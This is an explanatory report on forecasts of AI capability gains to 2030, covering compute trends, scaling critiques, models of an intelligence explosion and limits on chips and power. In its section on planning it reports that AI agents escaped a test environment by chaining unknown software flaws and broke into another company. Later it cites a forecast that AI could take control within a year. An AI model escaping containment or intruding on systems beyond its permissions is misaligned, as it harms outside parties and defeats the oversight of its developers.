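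Another version of this case is that compute growth will slow, but AI will make up the difference by speeding up research. Todd thinks that limits on chip production could reduce compute growth to about 1.5-fold a year from 2029. Algorithmic efficiency would then have to grow eightfold a year, instead of threefold, to keep effective compute growing twelvefold. Eightfold growth is 3 doublings and threefold growth is about 1.6, so research would have to advance 1.9 times as fast. That may be achievable, because if AI made researchers ten times as fast at half of their work, they would finish all of it 1.8 times as fast.

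This calculation assumes that slower compute growth would not slow research. Sevilla and Edelman think it probably would, because researchers find better methods by running many experiments, some large. In their main scenario, if compute growth fell to a tenth of its current rate, so would algorithmic progress. By the same rule, 1.5-fold growth in compute would cut the yearly gain in efficiency from threefold to about 1.4-fold. Effective compute would then only double each year, and progress that takes two years at the old rate would take nearly seven. To restore the old pace, AI would have to make research about 6.5 times as fast.

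Even if AI can help that much, there is no obvious reason its contribution would stay at the level needed to keep progress from slowing or accelerating. Edelman thinks that if research needs little experimental compute, automated AI researchers would lead to superintelligence almost immediately. AI's help is therefore a better argument for a few years of roughly steady gains than for a lasting trend.

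Supporters of the steady view mostly accept that the trend depends on its inputs, but they expect those inputs to keep growing for most of the period to 2030. In 2025 companies were already building the next generation of clusters, and Epoch AI judged their spending plans sufficient to continue the trend until at least 2028. It also found no good public evidence that scaling had stopped working. GPT-4.5, one of the first models to use substantially more training compute than GPT-4, scored about 20% higher than GPT-4o on PhD-level science questions, roughly in line with past scaling. Epoch AI also considers other arguments for an early slowdown, including shortages of data and power, but finds none compelling enough to replace extrapolation as the default forecast.

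Release also lags training, and Edelman allowed about a year for this. If compute growth slows in 2029, users may not see weaker gains until 2030. This reply makes the forecast fairly strong for 2027 and 2028. The forecast for 2030 also depends on investors paying for clusters that no one had ordered in 2025 or, on Todd's account, on AI being able to do a good part of its developers' research.

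## The case that gains slow or stop

Some forecasters accept that more compute brings more capability, but expect AI progress to slow because they think compute will grow more slowly. Others think that language models lack abilities that no amount of compute will give them. These arguments need separate tests, because compute growth could still slow in 2029 even if a model passes a test that critics thought impossible.

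### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a fall in compute growth would do to METR's time horizon. In their model the horizon rises with effective compute. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Once the pace of algorithmic progress has adjusted to the supply of compute, a simple rule follows:

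growth of the horizon = e × (1 + s) × growth of compute

Here, e measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute when methods stay the same, and s measures how strongly algorithmic efficiency responds to compute for experiments. With their estimate of 0.45 for e and 0.95 for s from related work, each doubling of research compute brings about 0.9 of a doubling in the horizon. If e and s stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute, measured in doublings per year, also halves the growth rate of the horizon.

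To check that e is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared small and large models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because the models in each family share the same training methods. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with training compute in a roughly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with some flattening at the top. They don't consider this decisive, and two model families are weak evidence for a constant that has to hold into the 2030s.

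One forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly. On that projection, AI would complete one-month tasks (about 167 working hours) with 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the past trend implies. It would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than the past trend implies. Compute growth may slow elsewhere too, partly because of long construction times, which Epoch AI estimates could delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035.

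Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins. If compute growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due a year later would take two years, and one due four years later would take eight. When Whitfill and colleagues also allowed for the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data, the projected delay to one-week tasks grew from two years to seven.

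The model's crucial assumption is that compute alone limits research. In the model, AI systems that do research therefore cannot speed up the search for better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues state that this rules out the feedback loop on which forecasts of acceleration depend. With human researchers added, halving compute growth still cuts the horizon's growth by about 45%, compared with 50% without them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) predicts a milder effect, with limits on compute slowing the horizon's growth "somewhat" and more investment in algorithms making up part of the loss.

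The forecast dates look outdated because they assume a doubling time of seven months, and the doubling time since 2024 has been closer to four. The rule could explain that change only if compute growth had risen from fourfold to about elevenfold a year, but Epoch AI still estimated four- to fivefold growth in late 2025. Reasoning training seems to have raised the horizon in a way that a constant e does not capture. The horizon was 16 hours in spring 2026, so it would reach one month in fewer than four doublings. If each doubling took four months, that would happen in 2027, before OpenAI's compute growth was due to slow. If each took eight, it would happen in 2028. The forecast of 2033 now looks much too late for that milestone, though the rule may still hold for later ones, such as one-year tasks at high reliability.

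### Ord's forecast of slowing from 2027

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that halving a model's remaining prediction error takes about a million times as much compute. Developers have done this once, and he thinks a third halving would probably be out of reach. The figure follows from published scaling laws, in which error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Each doubling of compute therefore removes about 3% of the remaining error, and halving the error takes 20 doublings.

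However, a small fall in prediction error can bring a large gain in ability. The increase in effective compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was not quite enough to halve the error, yet GPT-2 could barely stay on topic and GPT-4 could pass college entrance exams. The compute needed for the next halving is therefore a better guide to how long progress will take than to how useful it will be.

If effective compute kept growing twelvefold a year, the next millionfold increase, which would halve the error, would take five and a half years. A reply to Ord, *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, argues that growth would stay fast even if AI investment stopped rising as a share of the economy, because algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold. At the combined rate of about 4.2-fold a year, halving the error would take just under ten years. But Sevilla and Edelman argue that slower growth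 in compute would probably slow algorithmic progress too. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, halving the error would then take about 21 years.

In February 2026, Ord wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He based this timing mainly on reinforcement learning. He thought developers could increase reinforcement learning compute about tenfold before it matched the amount used for pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again after that, since GPT-4.5 had shown that they could afford a much larger run. The first tenfold increase appears to have already happened, since reinforcement learning now takes most of the training compute. Ord also expects the rising cost of long chains of reasoning to limit how far developers can extend them.

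*The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* claims that adding compute will matter less than it did, "maybe half as big a deal", but does not predict that AI will progress at half its present speed. It allows that someone may find a new way to use compute.

Ord expected "a bit of slowdown" in 2026 too, and the broad measures don't show one. Epoch AI's index kept roughly its earlier pace, and METR's November update found some capabilities still improving exponentially. But Ord had said that METR's horizons might keep rising because developers spent more on each attempt, and the chart doesn't separate that effect from improvements in the models. The results of 2026 therefore count only slightly against him. If the index gained 15 points again in a year when reinforcement learning was no longer growing faster than the rest of training, that would count a good deal more.

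### Abilities that more scale may not supply

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award in 2018 and left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, is the best-known critic of the language-model approach to AI. In 2025 he said that human-level AI might be "several years" away, but he expects it to come from "world models", systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions and use those predictions to plan.

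Yann LeCun bases part of his case on a comparison of data volumes, which IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reports from a recent interview. By his figures, a large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes each, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and at 2 megabytes a second the optic nerve has carried about 115 terabytes in that time. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. But much of what a child sees barely changes from one second to the next, so a byte of visual data may hold less information than a byte of text. Frontier developers also already train on images, audio and video, so the claim does not strictly apply to their models.

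LeCun says that language models cannot predict what an action will do and cannot plan by searching through possible sequences of actions, according to 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM：無法通往AGI*. For example, when asked whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away, many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there too. He thinks that a chain of reasoning doesn't fix this, because the model only searches for text that sounds like a good plan, and that tools and external memory also leave the underlying flaw in place.

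Some of his earlier claims have failed. In 2022 he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. According to 80,000 Hours, GPT-3.5 could answer a question about this with some consistency within months, and GPT-4 answered it easily. In an SBS interview, *진짜 혁명은 아직 오지도 않았다" 세계 최고 AI 석학의 경고*, apparently from his last months at Meta, he said that performance was saturating to some degree while investment rose. The best score on Epoch AI's index then rose by about 17 points in the 13 months after GPT-5.

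The claim about planning has also weakened. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents combined several unknown software flaws to escape a test environment and break into the company Hugging Face. Anthropic's Fable 5 finished the video game Pokémon FireRed from screen images alone in 50 hours, which is around human level. Both tasks require long sequences of actions in which early mistakes have consequences. The models can do work that LeCun expected to require a planner, whether or not they contain anything he would call one.

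LeCun's latest statements are more compatible with such results. In The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), he grants that language models excel at coding and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but points to AI's limits in the physical world. He says that no robot can do what a ten-year-old does without training, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, though a teenager learns to drive in hours. Records in mathematics and software are not evidence for or against that claim, and the claim gives no reason to expect slower gains in those fields, on which the main measures of progress rely most.

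French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs* reports that LeCun expects the industry to recognise by early 2027 that it needs a different approach. After the records of autumn 2026, such wide agreement looks unlikely by then. In Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs*, LeCun says it will take six or seven years to know whether his own route, world models, is on a good path even to animal-level intelligence. If language models did reach the limits he predicts before 2030, world models would probably arrive too late to sustain the overall pace.

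Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, revised his view much faster. In October 2025 he dismissed AI agents as "slop" and said they would need another decade to work. Two months later, after trying newer coding agents, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" (80,000 Hours quotes both remarks). The ten-year estimate was wrong for coding, but it could still hold for jobs in which an agent would have to learn from weeks of experience, which models still cannot do naturally after release.

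Gary Marcus's main complaint is that the models do not generalise reliably, so success on one problem does not guarantee success on a similar one. METR's figures allow a rough test of this. By September 2026 the best measured 80% horizon was about three hours, seven times GPT-5's, so reliability on tasks of a given length is clearly improving. But GPT-5's 50% horizon was between five and six times its 80% horizon, and the 50% horizon is still at least five times as long. Marcus is right that the length of task models can do dependably lags far behind the headline 50% figure. So far it has lagged by a fairly constant factor, which delays when people can trust a system with a given task but does not slow the trend.

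The steep rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is also evidence against a general inability to handle novelty, although novelty is easier to handle in a puzzle with a clear goal than in most jobs.

### How missing abilities could slow everything else

In an article for 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd, who expects fast progress, sets out what he considers the best case against it. He concedes that AI will become superhuman at well-defined tasks, including much of mathematics and coding. In this scenario, however, it stays poor at long, vague projects that depend on a lot of context, because no one can quickly check the results and so reinforcement learning has little feedback to use. Most professional jobs contain a large share of such work. Once AI has automated the checkable tasks, its revenue stops growing, and cheaper open models catch up and cut into profits. Developers can then no longer afford the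 next increase in compute, and progress slows even in the fields where reinforcement learning still works.

In this version, the limits of the method cause the shortage of inputs. This argument is a stronger forecast for 2030 than LeCun's because it doesn't require any ability to be permanently out of reach, only that the missing abilities arrive after the bills come due. Todd replies that AI is improving at messier tasks too, from a lower starting point. But in METR's November results, models did worst at work that called for judgment, which suggests that their performance on such tasks is still low.

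### What a full stall would need

A slowdown in inputs would not by itself stop progress. Hardware improves about 1.4-fold a year, so a developer with a constant budget still gets more compute each year. Spending would have to fall by nearly 30% a year to cancel that improvement. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, researchers with a fixed amount of compute keep finding better algorithms, but more and more slowly. Capability would stop rising altogether only if larger training runs, longer reasoning and new methods all stopped helping at about the same time.

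A sudden shock could bring gains closer to a stop. Todd thinks an invasion of Taiwan would probably destroy most of the factories that make the leading AI chips, but that progress could continue for a while on the chips already installed.

The people who make these arguments generally expect some progress to continue. Ord doubts that companies will completely stop any form of scaling. LeCun expects language models to become "even more useful" wherever writing code helps, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. Todd gives very rough odds of 40% for transformative AI within the next few years, 30% for a slower path that reaches it before 2036, and 30% for everything else, and he says each could easily move by 25 points depending on the day. The last 30% includes a future in which AI never manages long, vague projects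 but still gets much better at clearly defined tasks, so a full stall could account for only part of it.

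## The case that gains accelerate

If AI systems do part of AI research, each improvement in them can bring the next one sooner. This feedback loop is the main reason to expect gains to speed up before 2030, and Whitfill and colleagues left it out of their model of a compute slowdown. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Economists now ask how strong the loop must be to cause such an explosion, and what might stop it.

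### The simplest model of the loop

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers what happens once AI can do every task in AI research, if the number of chips stays fixed from then on. Software here means everything except the chips, including training methods, data and the scaffolding around a model. Software counts as having doubled when the same chips can do twice as much research, either because each automated researcher takes half the compute to run or because each one is more capable.

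Two forces then compete. Every doubling of software doubles the research that the chips do in a month. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so the next doubling takes more work than the last. The balance depends on the returns to research, r. If E is all the research effort so far and S is the level of software, both relative to the start, then

S = E^r

and software doubles r times whenever cumulative effort doubles. To double S, E must therefore grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Twice as much AI labour does that work, which gives

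time for a doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the previous doubling

At r = 1 the extra work and the extra labour cancel out. Above 1 each doubling is shorter than the last, and below 1 it is longer. Suppose the first doubling takes three months:

| | r = 1.25 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 2.6 months | 3 months | 3.6 months |
| Third doubling | 2.3 months | 3 months | 4.2 months |
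| Fourth doubling | 2.0 months | 3 months | 5.0 months |
| Software after 12 months | 38 times the start | 16 times | 10 times |
| Software after 18 months | 1,800 times the start | 64 times | 21 times |

If r is 1.25, all the doublings together take 23 months, after which the formula gives infinite software. Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to lower r at some point, but they see no reason for those limits to lie just above human ability. Doublings in the OECD's fastest scenario shorten at the rate this model gives when r is about 1.18.

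Even with r below 1, the loop would speed up software progress considerably. The chips that train a frontier model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Eth and Davidson expect that number to reach millions. They guess that this extra labour would cut software's doubling time from about six months to one or two. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, software would still improve about thirtyfold in the first year. That is roughly as fast as the best systems improve now, but it would require no new chips. The speed-up would be smaller if the first AI systems to do research needed thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought.

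### Estimates of r

Nobody has to wait for full automation to estimate r, because human research follows the same arithmetic. Researchers compare how often software efficiency has doubled in some field with how often the cumulative research effort has. Epoch AI's researchers have done this for several fields:

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
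| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 | |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning, data efficiency | 1.6 | |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | |

Most of these values are above 1, and Eth and Davidson argue that the true value of r is higher still. Efficiency estimates leave out the gains from fine-tuning and scaffolding, which might double r, and new abilities, which might double it again. Eth and Davidson's best guess is that r is between 1 and 4.

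There is a strong reason to use a lower value of r. In most of these fields, compute was also growing, and researchers used it to run larger experiments. The estimates therefore credit human effort with some progress that came from added compute, which the model holds fixed. The numerator of r, the growth rate of efficiency, is also uncertain. If language models' efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, r is 1. A newer estimate from Epoch AI puts efficiency growth at tenfold a year, which would make r about 2.1 with the same inputs.

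A fixed stock of chips could also limit progress directly, if the best algorithmic improvements mainly help large models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which each algorithmic advance helps only once a developer has enough compute to use it. A company with a fixed stock of chips would then reach a limit, and even excellent AI-designed algorithms would go unused until it got more chips.

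### How strong the loop is today

Eth and Davidson's model describes a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also ask how strong the feedback loop is while people still do much of the research. In this loop, better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when the one before it rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of these elasticities. If that product exceeds 1, progress accelerates even with no growth in staff or chips.

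They measure capability with Epoch AI's index. Raising a model's score by one point takes about 15% more effective compute, so if compute is fixed, algorithms must become about 15% more efficient. They put r at 1, which means that this efficiency gain requires about 15% more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a model that scores one point higher raises research effort by at least that much.

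The best available comparison falls short of that. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers reported in the spring of 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded, which gives a loop strength of about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gain. Research also needs compute, so it speeds up less than engineers' output does.

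But a loop of 0.6 would eventually make software progress two and a half times as fast as it would be without the loop, as long as staff and chips kept growing at their old rates. Progress would then stay at that pace. Each improvement would bring a further one 0.6 times as large, which would bring another, and so on. The series 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + ... adds up to 2.5. So METR's finding that Anthropic's rate of progress has roughly doubled, mainly because of AI, does not by itself show a loop that could run without new chips and staff.

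The loop seems to be getting stronger. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by November, Anthropic staff informally put the uplift at about twelvefold. If the company's models gained nine points in the seven months between the two reports, the usual pace at the frontier, each point corresponded to an increase of about 13% in the uplift. That is close to the threshold, though both figures are self-reported. If the models gained more than nine points, the increase per point was smaller.

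Even a loop that passes the threshold may later fall back below it. Suppose two parts of a training process each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that part's compute to zero would only halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI will be better at improving some algorithms than others. It will probably help most where it can easily check whether a change worked. They also consider acceleration more likely in easily verified skills, such as mathematics and code, than in the broader skills on which most of the economy depends.

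*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second loop, in which AI raises economic output and part of that output pays for more research. The two loops reinforce each other, so together they can produce explosive growth even if neither could alone. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economy-wide loop to be slower, although a single company can already use higher revenue to buy more chips.

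### Separate conditions for capability and efficiency

In Eth and Davidson's model, enough copies of a weak AI researcher can replace a strong one. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, finds this implausible in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). It would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks.

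An explosion needs the returns on both efficiency and capability to exceed 1. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people limit the overall pace, however efficiently AI does the rest. If it only becomes more capable, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow.

Tadepalli estimates the returns for efficiency by comparing two growth rates. The compute needed for a fixed level of performance has been falling about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms is 1.07, barely above the threshold. For capability, he combines METR's time horizon with the distribution of METR's task lengths, and concludes that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that people still do. Because his model holds chips fixed, he counts only the growth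 in the horizon that he credits to software, just under half of the total, and still gets returns of 3.45.

All the inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from plausible ranges. Capability and efficiency both improved fast enough for an explosion in 49% of the draws. Only capability did in 37%, only efficiency in 7%, and neither in 7%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect disagreement in the published evidence. He has more trust in the finding that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

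Whether r is just above or just below 1 matters less for the years to 2030 than these results suggest. In the simple model, an r of 1.07 shortens each doubling by only 4%. If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings would take about 25 months, compared with 31 months at an r of 0.99, the median in Tadepalli's simulations for the weaker condition. Progress would eventually explode in the first case and fade in the second, but they would reach a thousandfold improvement only half a year apart. The sudden takeoff that many people have in mind would require an r well above 1, as in the higher estimates for language models.

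Tadepalli also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. His model also doesn't include AI that is better than the best people at choosing research directions, though several of the fastest forecasts depend on such AI.

### Experiments and training time

Epoch AI estimated that about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on final training runs, with experiments using most of the rest. If the number of AI researchers grows tenfold but the supply of chips for experiments does not, many of the researchers may have to wait for chips. In one standard model, where labour and experiments matter equally, ten times the labour makes research 3.2 times as fast (the square root of ten). If every idea needs a fixed amount of experimental compute, extra labour does not speed up research once all the chips are in use.

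No one knows which case is closer to the truth. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studied how AI companies responded to changes in the relative price of staff and compute. Its estimates range from the two being needed in fixed proportions to one easily replacing the other. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies answer the question by randomly varying how much labour and compute research teams get, or at least by asking managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers or twice the chips.

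Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments every month. This helps most if small experiments predict what will work in a large model. If an idea has to be tested in a run close to frontier size, more small experiments are a poor substitute.

Training takes time as well as chips. If each new generation needs a training run of several months, the AI systems doing the research have to wait for their successors, however fast they think. Developers could use a doubling of training efficiency to halve the length of the run, but then they couldn't also use it to train a better model. Eth and Davidson think developers could gradually shorten runs this way while progress kept accelerating.

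*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats the time needed to go once round the loop as the quantity the debate has neglected. Growth can reach infinity at a definite date, as it does in the simple model, only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Otherwise growth can still be faster than exponential. Suppose a generation always takes four months, and successive generations improve software 2-fold, 3-fold, 4-fold and so on. Software would improve 24-fold in the first year and 210-fold in the second. Growth would accelerate dramatically without reaching infinity at any date, though that distinction would probably matter little to governments and companies.

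### Forecasts of an explosion in 2027

The most detailed forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, which roughly means that a company would rather have only its AI researchers than only the world's best human ones. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

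Only three months earlier, the group's most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given an even chance of such a researcher before 2029. METR's report on Anthropic did most to change their minds. From it they infer that AI has made progress there 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate, and then use several methods to project when the superhuman researcher arrives:

| Method | Projected date |
|---|---|
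| Extend the recent rise in "research taste", the skill of choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up that each ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of a software explosion, assuming one occurs | Some time in 2027 |
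| Keep only the runs of their own full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The dates agree well, but the methods share much of their evidence. Several rely on data from one company, and two use its staff's reports of their own productivity. The February date depends most heavily on a single number. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the full model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026, so the surviving runs are its most extreme ones. When Lifland and colleagues also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predictions moved later. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they say the modelling may contain errors.

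The simple projection of research taste has an advantage over the theoretical models because it doesn't assume that automation will speed up progress further. It assumes only that the recent pace continues, and still reaches a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. Arguing that r is below 1 is therefore not enough to reject that date. The better objections are that the recent pace might not last, or that skill at research tasks as measured now might not be enough for a researcher to work without people.

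Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, explains why doubling the pace of progress is a larger change than it sounds. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to be about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Software progress depends on labour and experiments, and if they matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times. Faster discovery also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much as without AI. Cotra compares this to a time warp in which each researcher does ten days of work for every day that passes outside. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

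By the same steps, if compute and software had contributed equally before, doubling the overall pace of progress requires software to advance three times as fast, which takes nine times the labour. Quadrupling it requires software to advance seven times as fast and takes 49 times the labour, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. AI labour might grow that quickly, because developers can use more copies as models get cheaper to run. But the pace of progress rises much more slowly than the number of AI researchers, unless the models also learn to get more out of each experiment.

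Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, reached a similar view after METR's report. In talks and an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he predicted very rapid progress soon and thought AI systems could take control within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

### How far the loop may be from running away

Ramez Naam thinks these forecasts mistake a useful tool for a runaway process. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to eventually improve itself without human help, but with diminishing returns, and he thinks a runaway would take a major conceptual breakthrough. He thinks even autonomy is some way off, and cites OpenAI's internal research tasks as evidence. On these, models working without help reached 80% success only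 on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes.

A second calculation in Cunningham and colleagues' paper shows how the gap could be that wide. Older estimates of the trade-off between better models and more copies imply that a gain of one ECI point is worth about 15 to 30% more AI researchers. The resulting increase in total research effort is proportional to the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. If that share is a tenth, one point adds 1.5 to 3% to research effort, which is a tenth to a fifth of the 15% required. Reaching 15% would require a share of at least half, and practically all of spending on the lower estimate.

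The staff reports imply a much stronger feedback loop, at 9 to 13% per point, but both methods have obvious faults. Engineers can easily misjudge their own productivity, and the estimated trade-off between better models and more copies comes from studies that predate today's agents. No company publishes how much of its research budget goes on running AI researchers. That share is certainly rising. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute that AI used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

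His 15-minute figure counts only work done without help, so it weakens the case for acceleration less than it seems to. An agent that fails alone but succeeds after one correction from a researcher can still save that researcher most of a day, and all the time saved strengthens the loop.

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, objects to how people talk about the loop and distinguishes two kinds of recursion. In "weak recursion", a technology is an important input to better versions of itself. Ironworkers used iron tools to make more and better iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. In "strong recursion", a technology plans and develops its successor on its own, which has never happened as far as anyone knows. Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion at AI companies and almost none of strong recursion. METR measured gains on well-specified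 tasks, and he suspects that people usually did the specifying. Companies also use enormously more compute to run AI for research than they used to, so he attributes the speed-up partly to spending.

The distinction helps because, as METR (2026) points out, people use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from the slightest feedback to a loop strong enough to change the course of progress. But Ball's distinction is based on who is in charge, while the models classify cases by the size of the effect. Tadepalli's loop can explode even though people always keep some of the tasks, and progress at a fully automated laboratory could fade if r were 0.7. An AI company's progress could therefore accelerate for years under what Ball calls weak recursion. Ball partly agrees, since he thinks weak recursion alone could bring faster gains over the next year or so than any seen so far.

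## Can computing power keep growing to 2030?

Much of the disagreement so far is about whether there will be enough chips. Forecasts of steady gains depend on training compute continuing to grow four- to fivefold a year, and most people who forecast a slowdown expect that it won't. Even automated researchers would need chips to run on and to test their ideas.

### Training runs and the sites that hold them

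Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. The largest run for which it has a figure is Grok 4's, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) released Grok 4 in July 2025, five months after Grok 3 became the first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed 10^26 FLOP.

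Public data is sparser after that. Developers rarely publish the size of their runs, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges limited data on closed frontier models since early 2025. If the trend held, the largest run of mid-2026 took about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, but no public figure confirms this. The quality of the new models doesn't show how large their runs were, because a smaller run can produce a better model.

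OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which had come out about six months earlier. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), this was because OpenAI focused on post-training (the stages after pretraining, including reinforcement learning) on a smaller model. Suppose a large model takes 100 units of compute to pretrain and 1 to post-train, and a small one takes 20 of each. The small model uses about 60% less compute in total but 20 times as much for post-training, which was then bringing the largest gains. Small models are also cheaper to run. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists prices for GPT-4.5 that were 10 to 15 times those of GPT-4o. But a developer can make this switch only once. When post-training already takes as much compute as pretraining, expanding either increases the total, and Epoch AI expected training compute to rise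 again with GPT-6.

AI data centers are harder to hide than training runs, and analysts measure their capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's peak speed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading clusters doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025, because developers used both more chips and better ones. Epoch AI estimates that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. That trend runs from 100,000 H100-equivalents at xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis to about 1.1 million planned for July 2026 at Colossus 2. It is based on ten data points, and when Epoch AI varied them within their likely errors, most of the resulting growth rates fell between 2.3- and 5.1-fold a year.

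Colossus 2 was still the largest AI data center in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Nothing much larger is due until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion and a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, should each reach about 3.5 million H100-equivalents around the end of that year.

A six-month training run on the whole of Colossus 2, at 8-bit precision and 30% of peak speed, would perform about 10^28 FLOP, enough to keep up with fivefold annual growth until spring 2027. Hyperion could perform 3.5 × 10^28 FLOP in the first half of 2028, but keeping up with the trend would then take 6 × 10^28. A developer that wants to stay on trend will therefore soon have to train across several sites. It also can't always count on having a whole site to itself, since Colossus 2, for example, has at least three users.

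### Chips and memory

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run developers could carry out by 2030, taking each possible limit separately:

| Limit | Supply for one developer in 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
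| Delays within a run | | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

It also considered training data, which has more to do with methods than with hardware. It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, ten thousand times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, and that power would run short before chips did.

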